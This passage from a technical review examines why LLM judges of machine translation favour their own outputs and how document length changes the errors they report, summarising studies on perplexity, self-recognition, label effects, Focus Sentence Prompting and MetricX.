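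The data cover question answering and summarisation, not translation. Nine models responded to 596 prompts, and three trained annotators and the same nine models rated the responses. GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own responses, while two older Claude models showed almost no self-preference. Llama 3 8B rated its own responses too low, mainly on faithfulness. The GPT and Claude judges also favoured other models from their own maker, so a judge can distort a comparison even when none of its own responses are included.

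These effects were small in absolute terms, but average scores mostly lay between 0.90 and 1.00, so a bias of this size can reverse the order of two close systems. The gap between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, was 0.02, about as large as the self-preference.

Most judges showed more self-preference on open questions than on summaries. A translation, like a summary, must stick to a given text, so self-preference may also be weaker in translation. Spiliopoulou and colleagues caution that the summarisation data are older and may have been in the models' training data.

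The human annotators often gave identical ratings, but their agreement beyond chance was low, averaging 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. If human scores are noisy, the regression can't fully adjust for quality, and γ includes some of a good model's real advantage. Spiliopoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis using scores from other makers' judge models instead of human scores and got similar results.

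The Last Translation Benchmark provides the numbers for a rough calculation of this kind on translation. It includes average scores from human annotators for several models that also served as judges, among them Qwen 3.7 Plus and Gemma 4:

| Who scored | Qwen's translations | Gemma's translations | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 3.7 Plus | 91.6 | 81.2 | 10.4 in favour of Qwen |
| Gemma 4 | 83.1 | 84.8 | 1.7 in favour of Gemma |
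| Human annotators | 63.7 | 57.7 | 6.0 in favour of Qwen |

By the formula from the invented example, Qwen's self-preference is 10.4 − 6.0 = 4.4 points and Gemma's is 1.7 + 6.0 = 7.7 points. But the judges use a narrower range of scores than the annotators. The annotators scored Google Translate and Gemini 3.1 Pro 37.6 points apart, while both judges scored them about 21 points apart. Converted to the judges' scale, the annotators' 6.0 points become about 3.4, which makes Qwen's self-preference 7.0 points and Gemma's 5.1.

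Both judges favour their own translations on either scale, but which judge does so more depends on the scale. This calculation is crude because the annotators rated a sample of 317 examples in 19 language pairs, while the judges' averages come from a larger evaluation set.

The choice of texts may also inflate the result. Contributors to the benchmark saw translations by up to ten models, including Gemma 4, and could submit a text only if most of those translations failed. If a model mistranslates a phrase because it can't interpret it correctly, it will probably miss the error as a judge too. Its score for its own translation will then be too high even without self-preference.

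### Judging round-trip translations in English

*M-GATE* (Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený, 2026) avoids having judges assess text in languages they may know poorly. A model translates English sentences into one of 29 languages and back, and three judges from different developers compare the result with the original. A judge can therefore assess a round trip through Fijian or Dzongkha by reading only English.

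Burkert and colleagues measured self-preference in this panel and validated its scores against professional annotators. The design may reduce the bias, because comparing a back-translation with the original English leaves less room for subjective preference than comparing texts in two languages. A round trip can also hide errors, because a model may choose a wrong word when translating out of English and restore the right one when translating back. Results from such a panel therefore may not hold for judges that compare a translation with a foreign-language source.

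### Two judges and only one family of translators

For *MITRA-Swarm*, Bhardwaj, Seth and colleagues (2026) translated 1,000 Sanskrit verses into English with a pipeline built on Google's Gemma models, under 12 experimental conditions. A Gemma 4 judge in the pipeline scored drafts and decided which to keep or revise. GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, then scored the finished translations with the same prompt. Gemma's scores were higher in every condition, by 1.9 to 6.8 points on a 100-point MQM scale. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this difference self-preference.

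In the invented example, this means comparing 92 with 78. Both judges scored only translations from the Gemma family, so their scores can't show whether the Gemma judge favours its own family or is more lenient in general. Bhardwaj and colleagues also collected no human scores that could show which judge was more accurate.

The size of the gap in different conditions reveals more. Adding it to GPT-4o-mini's average gives the average from the Gemma judge:

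| Condition | GPT-4o-mini's score | Gap | Gemma's score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single pass with a grammar guide | 85.23 | 1.94 | 87.17 |
| Single pass | 85.27 | 2.84 | 88.11 |
| Full pipeline | 85.90 | 5.43 | 91.33 |
| Best of five drafts | 85.58 | 6.79 | 92.37 |

Gemma models wrote the translations in all four conditions, but the gap more than doubles when the pipeline keeps the best of five drafts. A fixed bonus from the Gemma judge for its family's text would not explain this increase, because it would keep the gap about the same in every condition.

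Selection is the likely reason. A draft can get the top score because it is good or because the judge happened to overrate it. Picking the top scorer therefore tends to pick overrated drafts too, and a second judge won't repeat the same errors. From the single pass to the best of five, Gemma's average rose by 4.3 points and GPT-4o-mini's by only 0.3, so selection could account for about 4 of the 6.8 points. The remaining 2 to 3 points come from severity and self-preference, in unknown proportions.

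Bhardwaj and colleagues were still right to report only the scores from GPT-4o-mini, the outside judge. The full pipeline beat the single pass by 3.2 points on Gemma's scores, compared with 0.6 on GPT-4o-mini's.

They also found that GPT-4o-mini is unreliable at adding up its own penalties. The prompt asked for a list of errors and a total score, which starts at 100 and loses 25 points for each critical error, 5 for each major one and 1 for each minor one. The total didn't match the list for 96.4% of the translations, and the average discrepancy was 16.4 points. Adding three worked examples to the prompt reduced these figures to 79.3% and 8.5 points on a smaller sample.

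Even the reduced discrepancy is larger than any of the gaps between the two judges. Bhardwaj and colleagues therefore had a program calculate every total from the list of errors. This removes the arithmetic mistakes, but the judge's scores still depend on its instructions. Scores for the same translations with and without the worked examples correlated at only 0.47, where 1 would mean they rise and fall exactly together.

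### No measurements on whole documents

None of these experiments measures self-preference on translations of whole documents. The texts are sentences, verses or short passages, and the study with the most careful statistics includes no translations. Gao and colleagues also examined self-preference in judges that compare translations, but they too used single sentences. Guo and colleagues' claim about documents therefore remains untested.

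Results from single sentences can't show whether judges favour their own translations more or less strongly in documents. The preference could be stronger, because a longer text gives a judge more chances to respond to a familiar style. It could also be weaker, if a judge overlooks many details in a long text and so gives both translations nearly the same score.

Researchers would need about 1,600 documents to detect a bias of 2.5 points, the only DBG figure for translation, at twice its standard error. Sun and colleagues used 70 documents per language direction, which gives a win rate a standard error of about 6 points. Fewer than 1,600 would be enough if the judge and the human raters agreed on most pairs, but people would still have to read and compare two full translations of every document.

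## Why a judge favours its own text

A judge usually receives translations without names, so a preference for its own output must come from the text. One 2024 paper proposed that the judge favours wording that is predictable to it, and another that it can recognise its own text. Later studies added that the preferred text is often better, and that a label naming the author can change a score even when the text stays the same.

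These explanations can all be true at once. Most of the evidence comes from chat answers, summaries, code and medical advice, not from translations.

### Predictable wording

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Perplexity measures how poorly it predicts a whole text:

perplexity = 1 ÷ geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual tokens

If a model gives three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125, their geometric mean is 0.25 and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. The perplexity would be the same if the model had chosen each word from four equally likely ones. A model writes by picking likely words, so its own text tends to have low perplexity.

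Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed that judges reward this familiarity. Guo and colleagues cite this paper for their claim about GPT-4 and DeepSeek, but it contains no translations. Its data are 33,000 chatbot conversations in which people voted between answers from two models.

GPT-4 agreed with voters 94.5% of the time when they preferred its own answer, but only 42.5% of the time when they preferred the other model's. This gap of 52 percentage points was the largest among eight judges. Careless votes could explain part of it. Voters preferred GPT-4's answer in 1,960 of 2,238 pairs, so a few mistaken votes would make up a large share of the other 278. If 5% of all votes were wrong, a judge that always picked the better answer would still show a gap of about 36 points.

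To test the role of familiarity, Wataoka and colleagues calculated the perplexity of both answers in each pair for six open models. Most of these judges tended to pick the answer with the lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, and four did so more strongly than the human voters. For four of the six, the pattern was much the same whether or not the judge had written one of the answers. If authorship mattered in itself, a judge's own answers should have won more often than equally predictable answers by other models.

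The test leaves out GPT-4, the judge with the strongest bias, because OpenAI doesn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate its perplexity. One judge in the test, oasst-pythia-12b, favoured predictable answers more than the voters did, and its own answers were more predictable to it, yet it slightly underrated them. So familiarity alone evidently doesn't always produce self-preference.

Some of GPT-4's choices look more like a preference for a certain style of answer. When asked to list blue items, GPT-4 first explained that it couldn't see the user's surroundings, while GPT-3.5 just gave a list. The voters preferred GPT-3.5's list, but GPT-4 chose its own answer when it judged the two.

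Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, checked whether self-preference disappears when texts are equally predictable. Their judges decided whether an output met specific requirements, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. For simple instructions and code, a program established the right answer. For medical chat, where no program could do so, the standard was a majority vote among five judge models. The measure is the same for all three tasks:

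self-preference ratio = share of its own failures that a judge wrongly passes ÷ share of unrelated models' failures that it wrongly passes

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. Among the quarter of outputs that each judge found most predictable, the ratio was 1.48 for computer code, so familiarity doesn't seem to explain all of the self-preference. But the ratio was close to 1 for medical chat (1.03) and simple instructions (0.94). Sorting by quarters also matches texts for predictability only roughly, since a judge's own outputs may still be the most predictable within a quarter.

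### Recognising its own text

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) asked whether models prefer their own text because they recognise it. They use "recognise" to mean only that a model picks out the right text, without implying self-awareness. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise news articles, then showed each model one of its own summaries beside one by another model or a person. In separate questions, they asked the model which summary it had written and which was better.

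GPT-4 identified its own summaries 73.5% of the time without being trained to do so. To test whether recognition affects preference, Panickssery and colleagues used 500 articles to train GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries. Accuracy rose above 90%, and the models' preference for their own summaries increased almost linearly with their ability to recognise them. The relationship also held when a model was trained on one collection of articles and tested on another.

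They ruled out the alternative explanation that training had simply improved the summaries, because the judges slightly preferred the summaries from before training. As a further control, they trained models on unrelated tasks, such as deciding which summary had more vowels. These models fell on the same line.

That control supports a link between recognition and preference, but it doesn't show which causes which. Training on vowels teaches a model nothing about authorship, so something else may have changed both measures. One possibility is confidence, because training made the models' answers more extreme and both measures are calculated from how confident the model is in its answer.

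Another problem is that the questions about self-recognition and quality have the same format. In both, the model is given two summaries and asked to reply "1" or "2". A model trained to reply with the number of its own summary may keep doing so when the question changes to quality. Its measured self-preference would then rise for a reason that doesn't apply to a judge without that training. Panickssery and colleagues describe their results as evidence for a causal link, not proof of one.

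Pombal and colleagues looked for the link in nine open models without training them. They asked each judge whether it had written a given output, and then compared the outputs it recognised with those it didn't:

| Task | Ratio when the judge recognised its output | Ratio when it did not |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Computer code | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| Medical chat | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| Simple instructions | 1.16 | 1.09 |

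The difference is large for code and small for simple instructions. Cause and effect could also be reversed, if a model is more likely to label a text as its own when it judges the text to be correct.

### Better answers and shared mistakes

A strong model has good reason to prefer its own answers. In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025; not the group behind the DBG score) studied mathematics, factual questions and programming tasks, where answers can be checked. They gave each of 11 judges its own answers paired with another model's, and looked at the pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

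In mathematics, when Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer from these pairs, that answer was right 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. Both figures can be true because the model is seldom wrong. If its answer is correct in 96 of 100 pairs and it picks all 96, then picking its own answer in 86% of the other four adds only three or four wrong choices.

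Stronger models made fewer errors but were more likely to favour their own answers when those were wrong. A judge may miss an error because it makes the same one itself, as with misread phrases in the Last Translation Benchmark. It would then prefer any answer containing that error, whoever wrote it, so the preference need not be favouritism.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* by taking questions a judge had itself answered incorrectly and comparing its votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples from earlier findings remained statistically significant, but these accounted for 89.6% of the total self-preference, measured by probability. Poor judging therefore explains many individual cases, but apparently not the strongest ones.

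Pombal and colleagues' results for code support the same conclusion. As a judge, GPT-5 wrongly passed 38% of the tests that its own programs had failed, compared with 1.9% of those that unrelated models' programs had failed, a ratio of about 20. Most judges had much lower ratios, between 1 and 2. GPT-5's errors may be harder to spot because it is a better programmer. But the ratio was still 5.5 when Pombal and colleagues compared it only with Claude Sonnet 4.5, using only tests that both models' programs had failed.

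But two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs. When GPT-5 judges its own program and Claude's, its own bug may come from a misunderstanding that also affects its verdict, while Claude's bug may be easy for it to detect. Objective criteria prevent disputes about what counts as good, but they can't help a judge detect an error caused by a misunderstanding it shares.

Reasoning might help with such errors. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they reasoned before giving a verdict, but Pombal and colleagues found no such benefit for GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 on simple instructions. The studies' different measures could explain the conflicting results. Chen and colleagues' rate falls whenever a judge becomes more accurate, whereas Pombal and colleagues' self-preference ratio falls only if errors about the judge's own text decrease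 faster than errors about other text. Reasoning could therefore make a judge more accurate without making it more impartial.

### Taking style away

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, removed style by giving judges no text written by a model. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 story elements from a list of 200 ready-made sentences. The same models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 without being told which model had made each one. The selections still reflected the models' preferences, since a simple classifier could match them to the right model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

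Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher scores on average, but nearly every judge scored some of these selections highly. After Chae and colleagues adjusted for the quality of the selections and the severity of the judges, an average advantage of 0.18 points remained. It fell to zero when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores. When they kept all ten judges and allowed the effect to differ between them, the estimate was again 0.18, but it ranged from −0.08 to 0.44, so the effect could easily be zero.

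The judges showed no clear self-preference on average, but they varied considerably. Some may have favoured their own selections, while others may have marked them down.

Chae and colleagues then told judges, sometimes falsely, that a selection was "your own selection" or that it came from "another language model". Selections scored 0.43 points higher when labelled as the judge's own than when labelled as another model's, regardless of their true source. Compared with the scores they had given without labels, six of the ten judges both raised scores for selections labelled as their own and lowered scores for those labelled as another model's.

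Chae and colleagues paired selections that the judge had scored about equally without labels, which removed any prior preference. This design guaranteed that the true author would make no difference in the experiment. The judge favoured text labelled as its own, regardless of who wrote it.

Chae and colleagues found the effect in research proposals as well as story elements. Another model had rewritten the proposals in a uniform style. The effect there was about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale, but the "own" label lowered scores for feasibility. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues had found that GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 similarly preferred whichever summary carried their label, though only for one of two collections of articles.

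Chae and colleagues argue that their unlabelled results count against familiarity as the explanation, because a model's own selections should be the most familiar to it. This argument is weak because they didn't measure perplexity, and a sentence that a model picks from a list doesn't necessarily have low perplexity for that model.

### Why hiding names may not help

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) reports clear self-preference. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, and each model then ranked all eight answers without seeing who had written them. On average, a judge ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges ranked it. All eight models favoured their own answers, by between 0.32 places (Qwen 3.8 27B) and 2.94 places (GPT-5.6 Sol).

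As in the rankings by Xu and colleagues, the judges used for comparison also favour their own text, which inflates the average somewhat. If the judges agreed in all other respects, this inflation would account for about an eighth of the 1.22 places.

Ansari and colleagues repeated the ranking for 200 of the questions with the models' names shown, and self-preference fell slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places. The names were therefore not necessary for the bias.

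These results seem to conflict with those for story elements:

| What the judges assessed | Without labels | With labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selections of ready-made sentences | No clear self-preference on average | "Your own" label scores 0.43 points higher than "another language model" |
| Full medical answers | Own answer 1.24 places higher | Own answer 1.15 places higher |

Both can be right if style can signal authorship as a label does. A medical answer has the wording, layout and habits of argument of the model that wrote it. A judge can respond to these without being told who wrote it, so a label adds little. Ready-made sentences have no such features, so a label is the only obvious sign of authorship. *Beyond the Surface*, which introduced the DBG score, also found that the style of a response influences self-preference.

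The labels weren't equivalent either. "Your own selection" is unambiguous, but a name such as GPT-5.6 Sol can suggest authorship only if the model connects that name with itself. A model may not have learned its own release name.

Ansari and colleagues inferred the role of style from the results without names and did not test it directly. A direct test would have the same judges rank the medical answers before and after someone rewrote them all in one style. Doctors have not yet rated the answers either, so some of the preference may be defensible. A model that favours completeness, for example, will write thorough answers and rank thorough answers highly. Removing the list of scoring criteria from the prompt didn't reduce the effect, so the criteria weren't the cause.

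### What applies to translation

In the experiment with story elements, Chae and colleagues kept the wording fixed and let the content vary. Translation is almost the reverse, because the source text fixes most of the content and leaves the wording open. Two good translations therefore differ less than two medical answers do, but much of the remaining difference is style. If judges give higher scores to familiar wording, self-preference could persist in translation. If they mainly give higher scores to the content they would have generated, it should be weaker.

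Real quality is the only explanation with direct evidence from translation. In the round-trip test, Burkert and colleagues found that judges gave much higher scores to models from their own maker, mostly because those models were strong translators. After they adjusted for quality, the remaining preference was small and came mainly from the Google judge.

The judges in that test also favoured their own model no more than they favoured other models from the same maker. This fits better with a preference for a style that related models share than with each judge recognising its own text. However, the comparison can only detect biases that differ between judges, so it wouldn't detect a preference for typical LLM phrasing that all three shared.

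The evidence for familiarity in translation is indirect. Gao and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning exposes a model to so much of its own text that it comes to favour translations with the same patterns, but they don't test this explanation. Xu and colleagues link self-bias to the narrow set of patterns that models use in languages they know poorly. Neither study compared translations of equal quality but different perplexity. Researchers could do this with an open model as the judge and translations that people have already scored.

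It is also unclear whether longer texts strengthen the preference. For code, Pombal and colleagues found that the self-preference ratio rose from 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's outputs to 5.32 for the longest. Ansari and colleagues found less self-preference when a medical answer was longer than usual for its model, but more when a simulated consultation was longer than usual. In these tasks, length depends largely on the model, and a longer output may contain different content, whereas a translation is usually longer because its source is longer.

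## How document length changes the errors a judge reports

A judge that lists errors should find the same ones whether it reads a translation whole or in pieces. This property is called length invariance, and the judges researchers have tested don't have it. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Tobias Domhan and Dawei Zhu of Amazon gave three judges the same translations at different lengths, and the judges reported fewer errors when the inputs were longer. Unlike self-preference, this fault can affect a translation by any model.

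### The same translations at three lengths

Domhan and Zhu used translations from the 2024 WMT metrics task, in which human annotators had marked MQM errors segment by segment. The translations run from English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese. Domhan and Zhu joined the segments back into their original documents, then joined random groups of five documents to get even longer inputs:

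| Input | Average length in tokens | Average number of segments | Inputs per language direction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Segment | 103 | 1 | 22,834 |
| Document | 507 | 5 | 4,474 |
| Five documents | 2,713 | 25 | 913 |

These lengths count the source and the translation together. An average document therefore has only about 250 tokens in each language, which is a paragraph or two, and a group of five has about 1,350. Gupta's TED talk, with almost 900 words, is close to the longest setting.

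The judges were late-2024 versions of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Domhan and Zhu gave them all the GEMBA-MQM prompt, changed slightly so that the judge also explains each error. The total number of errors reported fell as the inputs grew, whereas a judge unaffected by length would list as many errors in a document as in its five segments combined.

For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, system ranking accuracy fell as well. Short error lists can make a ranking less accurate. Suppose one translation of a document has 10 errors and another has 30. If the judge stops after listing eight errors in each, their order depends on how severe the listed errors are.

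The human ratings can't have caused the decline, because they were the same at every length. Domhan and Zhu combined the errors that annotators had marked in each document's segments. The experiment therefore tests whether a judge still detects ordinary errors in a long text, not whether it detects inconsistent terms or unclear pronouns across sentences, which Domhan and Zhu leave to later research.

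### Why the lists are too short

Domhan and Zhu suggest that the judges aren't used to writing answers as long as a whole document requires. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the errors in a whole English–German document, its answer averaged about 300 tokens. When it judged the same document segment by segment, its answers added up to about 1,000 tokens. Each error listed in the style of the prompt's examples takes roughly 60 tokens, so these totals correspond to about five errors and about sixteen.

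Domhan and Zhu found that 99% of chatbot answers in ordinary conversations were shorter than 516 tokens. A full list of the errors in a document is thus longer than almost anything a chatbot normally writes.

This account is plausible, but other results in the same study suggest that it is incomplete. If answer length were the only problem, shorter entries should help, because more of them would fit. But when Domhan and Zhu ran the prompt without explanations, which makes each entry much shorter, GPT-4o's ranking accuracy fell even more steeply with length. This comparison doesn't rule out a limit on answer length, because explanations may help a judge in other ways. Long inputs may also be harder to assess in themselves. Domhan and Zhu cite earlier work in which language models reasoned less well as their inputs grew.

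Asking the judge for an overall score from 0 to 100 after the list of errors didn't make the rankings of long texts more accurate either, even though a single number takes up almost no space. The judge may base its score on the list it has just written, in which case the score won't reflect any errors the list left out.

### Focus Sentence Prompting step by step

The remedy that works without any training is Focus Sentence Prompting (FSP), which keeps each of the judge's answers short:

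1. A program splits the translation into sentences. Domhan and Zhu used the segments of the test set instead.
2. The program writes a prompt with the MQM instructions, the full source and the full translation.
3. It adds one sentence of the translation and tells the judge to mark errors in that sentence only.
4. The judge lists the errors, each with an explanation, a category and a severity.
5. The program repeats this for every sentence and adds up the penalties.

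The prompt doesn't include the matching source sentence, so the judge has to find it in the source text. This lets FSP handle translations that merge or split sentences, which metrics like d-COMET can't do. The judge can also use the rest of the document to work out, for example, who a pronoun refers to.

With FSP, the number of reported errors stayed much steadier as inputs grew, especially for GPT-4o. Because a judge can mark errors that don't exist, Domhan and Zhu also compared the marked words with those that human annotators had marked. In long texts, the overlap was greater with FSP than with the ordinary prompt, so at least some of the additional errors were real.

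FSP also ranked systems more accurately than the other prompts in most settings, and its advantage was clearest on groups of five documents. On single segments, where length isn't a problem, GPT-4o with FSP ranked 86.5% of system pairs in the same order as the human ratings. The learned metric MetricX-24 reached 86.6% and BLEU 62.7%, both using reference translations that GPT-4o didn't have.

A drawback of FSP is that it sends the judge the document again for every sentence. A group of five documents has about 25 segments and 2,713 tokens, so FSP sends roughly 68,000 tokens instead of 2,713. All prompts for a document begin with the same text, which providers can store and reuse at a lower price (prompt caching), but the judge must still write 25 answers.

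### Sentences that FSP never asks about

FSP can't penalize the omission of an entire sentence, as Domhan and Zhu acknowledge, and this matters for the DeepSeek example. The program goes through only the sentences that appear in the translation. A judge can still mark a phrase that is missing from one of those sentences, since the prompt names omission as a type of error.

The arithmetic can even reward the omission. Take a source text of 40 sentences and two translations in which every sentence has one minor error. The second translation leaves out 16 of the sentences:

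| Translation | Sentences | Total penalty | Penalty per sentence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | 40 | 40 | 1.0 |
| Shortened | 24 | 24 | 1.0 |

If the evaluator adds up the penalties, the shortened translation wins, because the missing sentences can't contain errors. If the evaluator averages them, the two translations tie. Neither method penalizes the missing 40% of the text. Dividing each total by the number of source sentences doesn't help, because that number is 40 for both translations, so the shortened one still wins.

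Anyone who uses FSP therefore needs a separate check for completeness. Tan and colleagues, who scored literary translations with FSP, checked this by comparing the length of each translation with the length of its source.

### Matching the examples or the training data to the text

Domhan and Zhu also tried two ways to make a judge work through a whole document in one request. The first was to change the examples in the prompt. The three examples in GEMBA-MQM are single segments with three or four errors each, which might lead a judge to expect a short list. Domhan and Zhu replaced them with five annotated examples about as long as the text to be judged. This barely increased the number of reported errors, and ranking accuracy still fell sharply on longer texts.

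The second was fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on examples of one task. Domhan and Zhu took human MQM annotations from the 2023 WMT task and built examples of all three lengths:

| Training example | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Segment | 35,472 |
| Document | 6,530 |
| Five documents | 1,305 |
| **Total** | **43,307** |

After being trained on these examples for two passes, GPT-4o reported errors at a more even rate across document lengths and kept its high ranking accuracy. The training data covered English–German, Hebrew–English and Chinese–English, and only English–German was also in the test. But the improvement appeared in all three test directions, which suggests that the model learned something general about the task.

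The fine-tuned judge listed fewer errors than the other judges in both segments and documents, yet it ranked systems well. Consistency across lengths seems to matter more for ranking than the number of errors found, though Domhan and Zhu describe their evidence for this link only as a hint. A short list of errors is still a disadvantage for a developer who wants to know what to fix.

Domhan and Zhu recommend fine-tuning where possible, partly because of the blind spot in FSP. A fine-tuned judge reads both texts in full and can report that a sentence is missing. Domhan and Zhu didn't test it on translations with deleted sentences, so it is uncertain whether it would report them. It may not have learned much about such omissions from its training examples, because they come from translations that annotators marked segment by segment.

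### Error-free passages that lose points

In *Penalizing Length*, the second main study of length, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that judges and learned metrics report more errors as a text grows, even when the added text is correct. This initially seems to contradict the first study.

Zhang and colleagues took English documents and their translations into ten languages. Professional translators had revised the translations with the full document in view. The researchers made five passages from the first five segments of each document. The first passage contains only the first segment, the second contains the first two, and so on. They treat the translations as free of errors, so every passage should get the same perfect score.

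All six metrics gave the five-segment passages lower average scores than the one-segment passages, and they did so in every language. None of the metrics used a reference. Four of them were AutoMQM judges, whose scores come from a list of errors. On the 100-point scale that Zhang and colleagues use, a minor MQM error costs 4 points and a major one 20, so the losses can be converted into minor errors:

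| Metric | Points lost, by language | Equivalent in minor errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MetricX-24 (learned) | 4.0 to 8.0 | 1.0 to 2.0 |
| CometKiwi (learned) | 1.5 to 5.6 | – |
| Gemini 2.0 (fine-tuned judge) | 1.7 to 5.3 | 0.4 to 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (prompted judge) | 1.8 to 8.6 | 0.5 to 2.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (prompted judge) | 2.5 to 9.3 | 0.6 to 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B (prompted judge) | 5.4 to 13.5 | 1.4 to 3.4 |

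CometKiwi has no entry in the last column because it doesn't predict MQM penalties.

Zhang and colleagues left out any document whose first five segments exceeded 500 tokens, because MetricX can't read more than 512 tokens in this set-up. The results therefore apply to short passages of about five to ten sentences.

Zhang and colleagues call the losses a bias against length. For the judges that list errors, a simpler explanation is that they report false errors at a constant rate, which would lower the scores of longer passages even if the judges treated each segment the same way. Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss amounts to one false minor error for every two to nine added segments. To separate the two explanations, researchers would also need to have the judge score the five segments separately, then compare the total with its score for the whole passage.

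Some of the reported errors may also be real. Even careful translators make small mistakes, and longer passages contain more of them. Zhang and colleagues accept this but argue that the losses are too large for real errors to explain. Their argument is convincing for Qwen3-8B's largest losses. For Gemini 2.5 Pro in its best language, however, a loss equal to half a minor error over four added segments could easily come from real errors.

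In another test with German and Chinese, Zhang and colleagues put an error into the first segment and again added correct text. When the error was major, it changed MetricX's scores less as the passage grew. A minor error made little difference. The fine-tuned Gemini judge showed no consistent pattern. Giving MetricX a reference translation also reduced this loss of sensitivity, but didn't remove it.

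### The cause in MetricX

For MetricX, Zhang and colleagues traced the loss to the training data. They joined neighbouring segments from WMT test sets into blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens. The longer the blocks, the fewer had perfect human scores, and MetricX's scores followed the same pattern. A model trained on such data can learn to associate length with errors, and then predict errors in a long text that has none.

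This is a reasonable guess about a typical translation, since longer texts usually contain more errors, but it is wrong when the translation is unusually good.

To test the explanation, Zhang and colleagues trained a version of MetricX to predict error density:

error density = MQM penalty ÷ length of the segment

A translation of 50 tokens with 1 penalty point and one of 500 tokens with 10 points both have a density of 0.02 points per token, so the model can no longer base its prediction on length. The program then multiplies the predicted density by the length to get an ordinary score.

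With this change, the scores of error-free passages fell less steeply once they had more than three segments. This supports the idea that the training data caused at least part of the problem. The new version agreed with human rankings of systems about as well as the old one. Its soft pairwise accuracy rose from 86.9 to 87.8 on sentences but fell from 85.9 to 84.7 on the longest texts, blocks of up to 2,000 tokens, where one might have expected the change to help most.

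Zhang and colleagues also argue that a larger model wouldn't solve the problem, but they compared the three sizes of MetricX only on pairs of equally good translations, not on the growing passages.

None of this establishes why prompted judges deduct points. Zhang and colleagues gave Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama and Qwen three worked examples but didn't train them on MQM scores. These judges deduct points for specific errors that they list, while MetricX outputs a single number. They may mark acceptable wording as wrong because the prompt asks them to look for errors.

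The fine-tuned Gemini 2.0 judge is a less clear case because it could have learned the same association as MetricX from its training data. Domhan and Zhu's fine-tuning experiment shows that training on texts of different lengths can change how an LLM judge responds to length, but not that a lack of such training caused the problem.

### How both results can be true

The two studies make different comparisons. Zhang and colleagues compare a long text with a short one, while Domhan and Zhu compare a long text with the same text in pieces. Both results follow if the number of reported errors rises with length, but more slowly than the text does. In this invented example, a judge reports two errors in an average segment:

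| Text | Errors when judged in pieces | Errors when judged whole | Errors per segment when judged whole |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 segment | 2 | 2 | 2.0 |
| 5 segments | 10 | 6 | 1.2 |
| 25 segments | 50 | 12 | 0.5 |

The third column shows that the judge lists more errors as the text grows and the score gets worse, as Zhang and colleagues found. Comparing it with the second column shows that the judge lists a smaller share of the errors in a longer text, as Domhan and Zhu found. It lists 6 of the 10 errors in a text of five segments, but only 12 of the 50 in a text of 25 segments.

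The answer lengths from Claude 3.5 Sonnet fit this pattern. English–German documents have almost six segments on average, so the 1,000 tokens for separate segments come to about 170 per segment. The answer for a whole document had about 300 tokens, less than twice as many, although the text was almost six times as long.

However, no experiment has yet shown both effects in the same texts. The passages from Zhang and colleagues were supposed to be free of errors and had at most five segments, while those from Domhan and Zhu contained real errors and were up to five times as long. Length may also affect false alarms and missed errors differently. As texts get longer, a judge might keep marking acceptable wording as wrong while overlooking more real errors.

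If the hypothetical pattern holds, a judge's scores for texts of different lengths aren't comparable. A long document looks worse than a short one of the same quality when penalties are totaled, but better when they are averaged per segment. Comparing two complete translations of the same document avoids this problem because they have similar lengths, but the judge may still miss the errors that distinguish them.

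### What newer judges report

The judges in the study by Domhan and Zhu are now two years old. Newer models may list more errors, but they still miss some in short texts. When Popov and colleagues ran GEMBA-MQM on GPT-5.4, the model found 45% of the severe errors that linguists had marked in English–Russian segments, while another linguist found 65%. Splitting a document into segments can therefore recover only the errors that a judge would notice in a segment.

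Two other studies from 2026 used newer models to judge whole documents. Neither gave a judge the same text at several lengths, so they can't confirm or refute the earlier result, but they do show that a raw count of errors means little.

Abdulmumin, Gwadabe and colleagues (2026), in *AfriScience-MT*, tested translations of scientific abstracts and summaries between English and six African languages. The test documents have about 35 sentences on average. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite compared each translation with a human reference, using the same four criteria that Sun and colleagues had given GPT-4:

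| Average per document | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency score (1 to 5) | 3.32 | 3.75 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy errors | 0.71 | 4.71 | 0.12 |
| Lexical cohesion errors | 0.38 | 3.03 | −0.59 |
| Grammatical cohesion errors | 0.27 | 2.79 | −0.60 |

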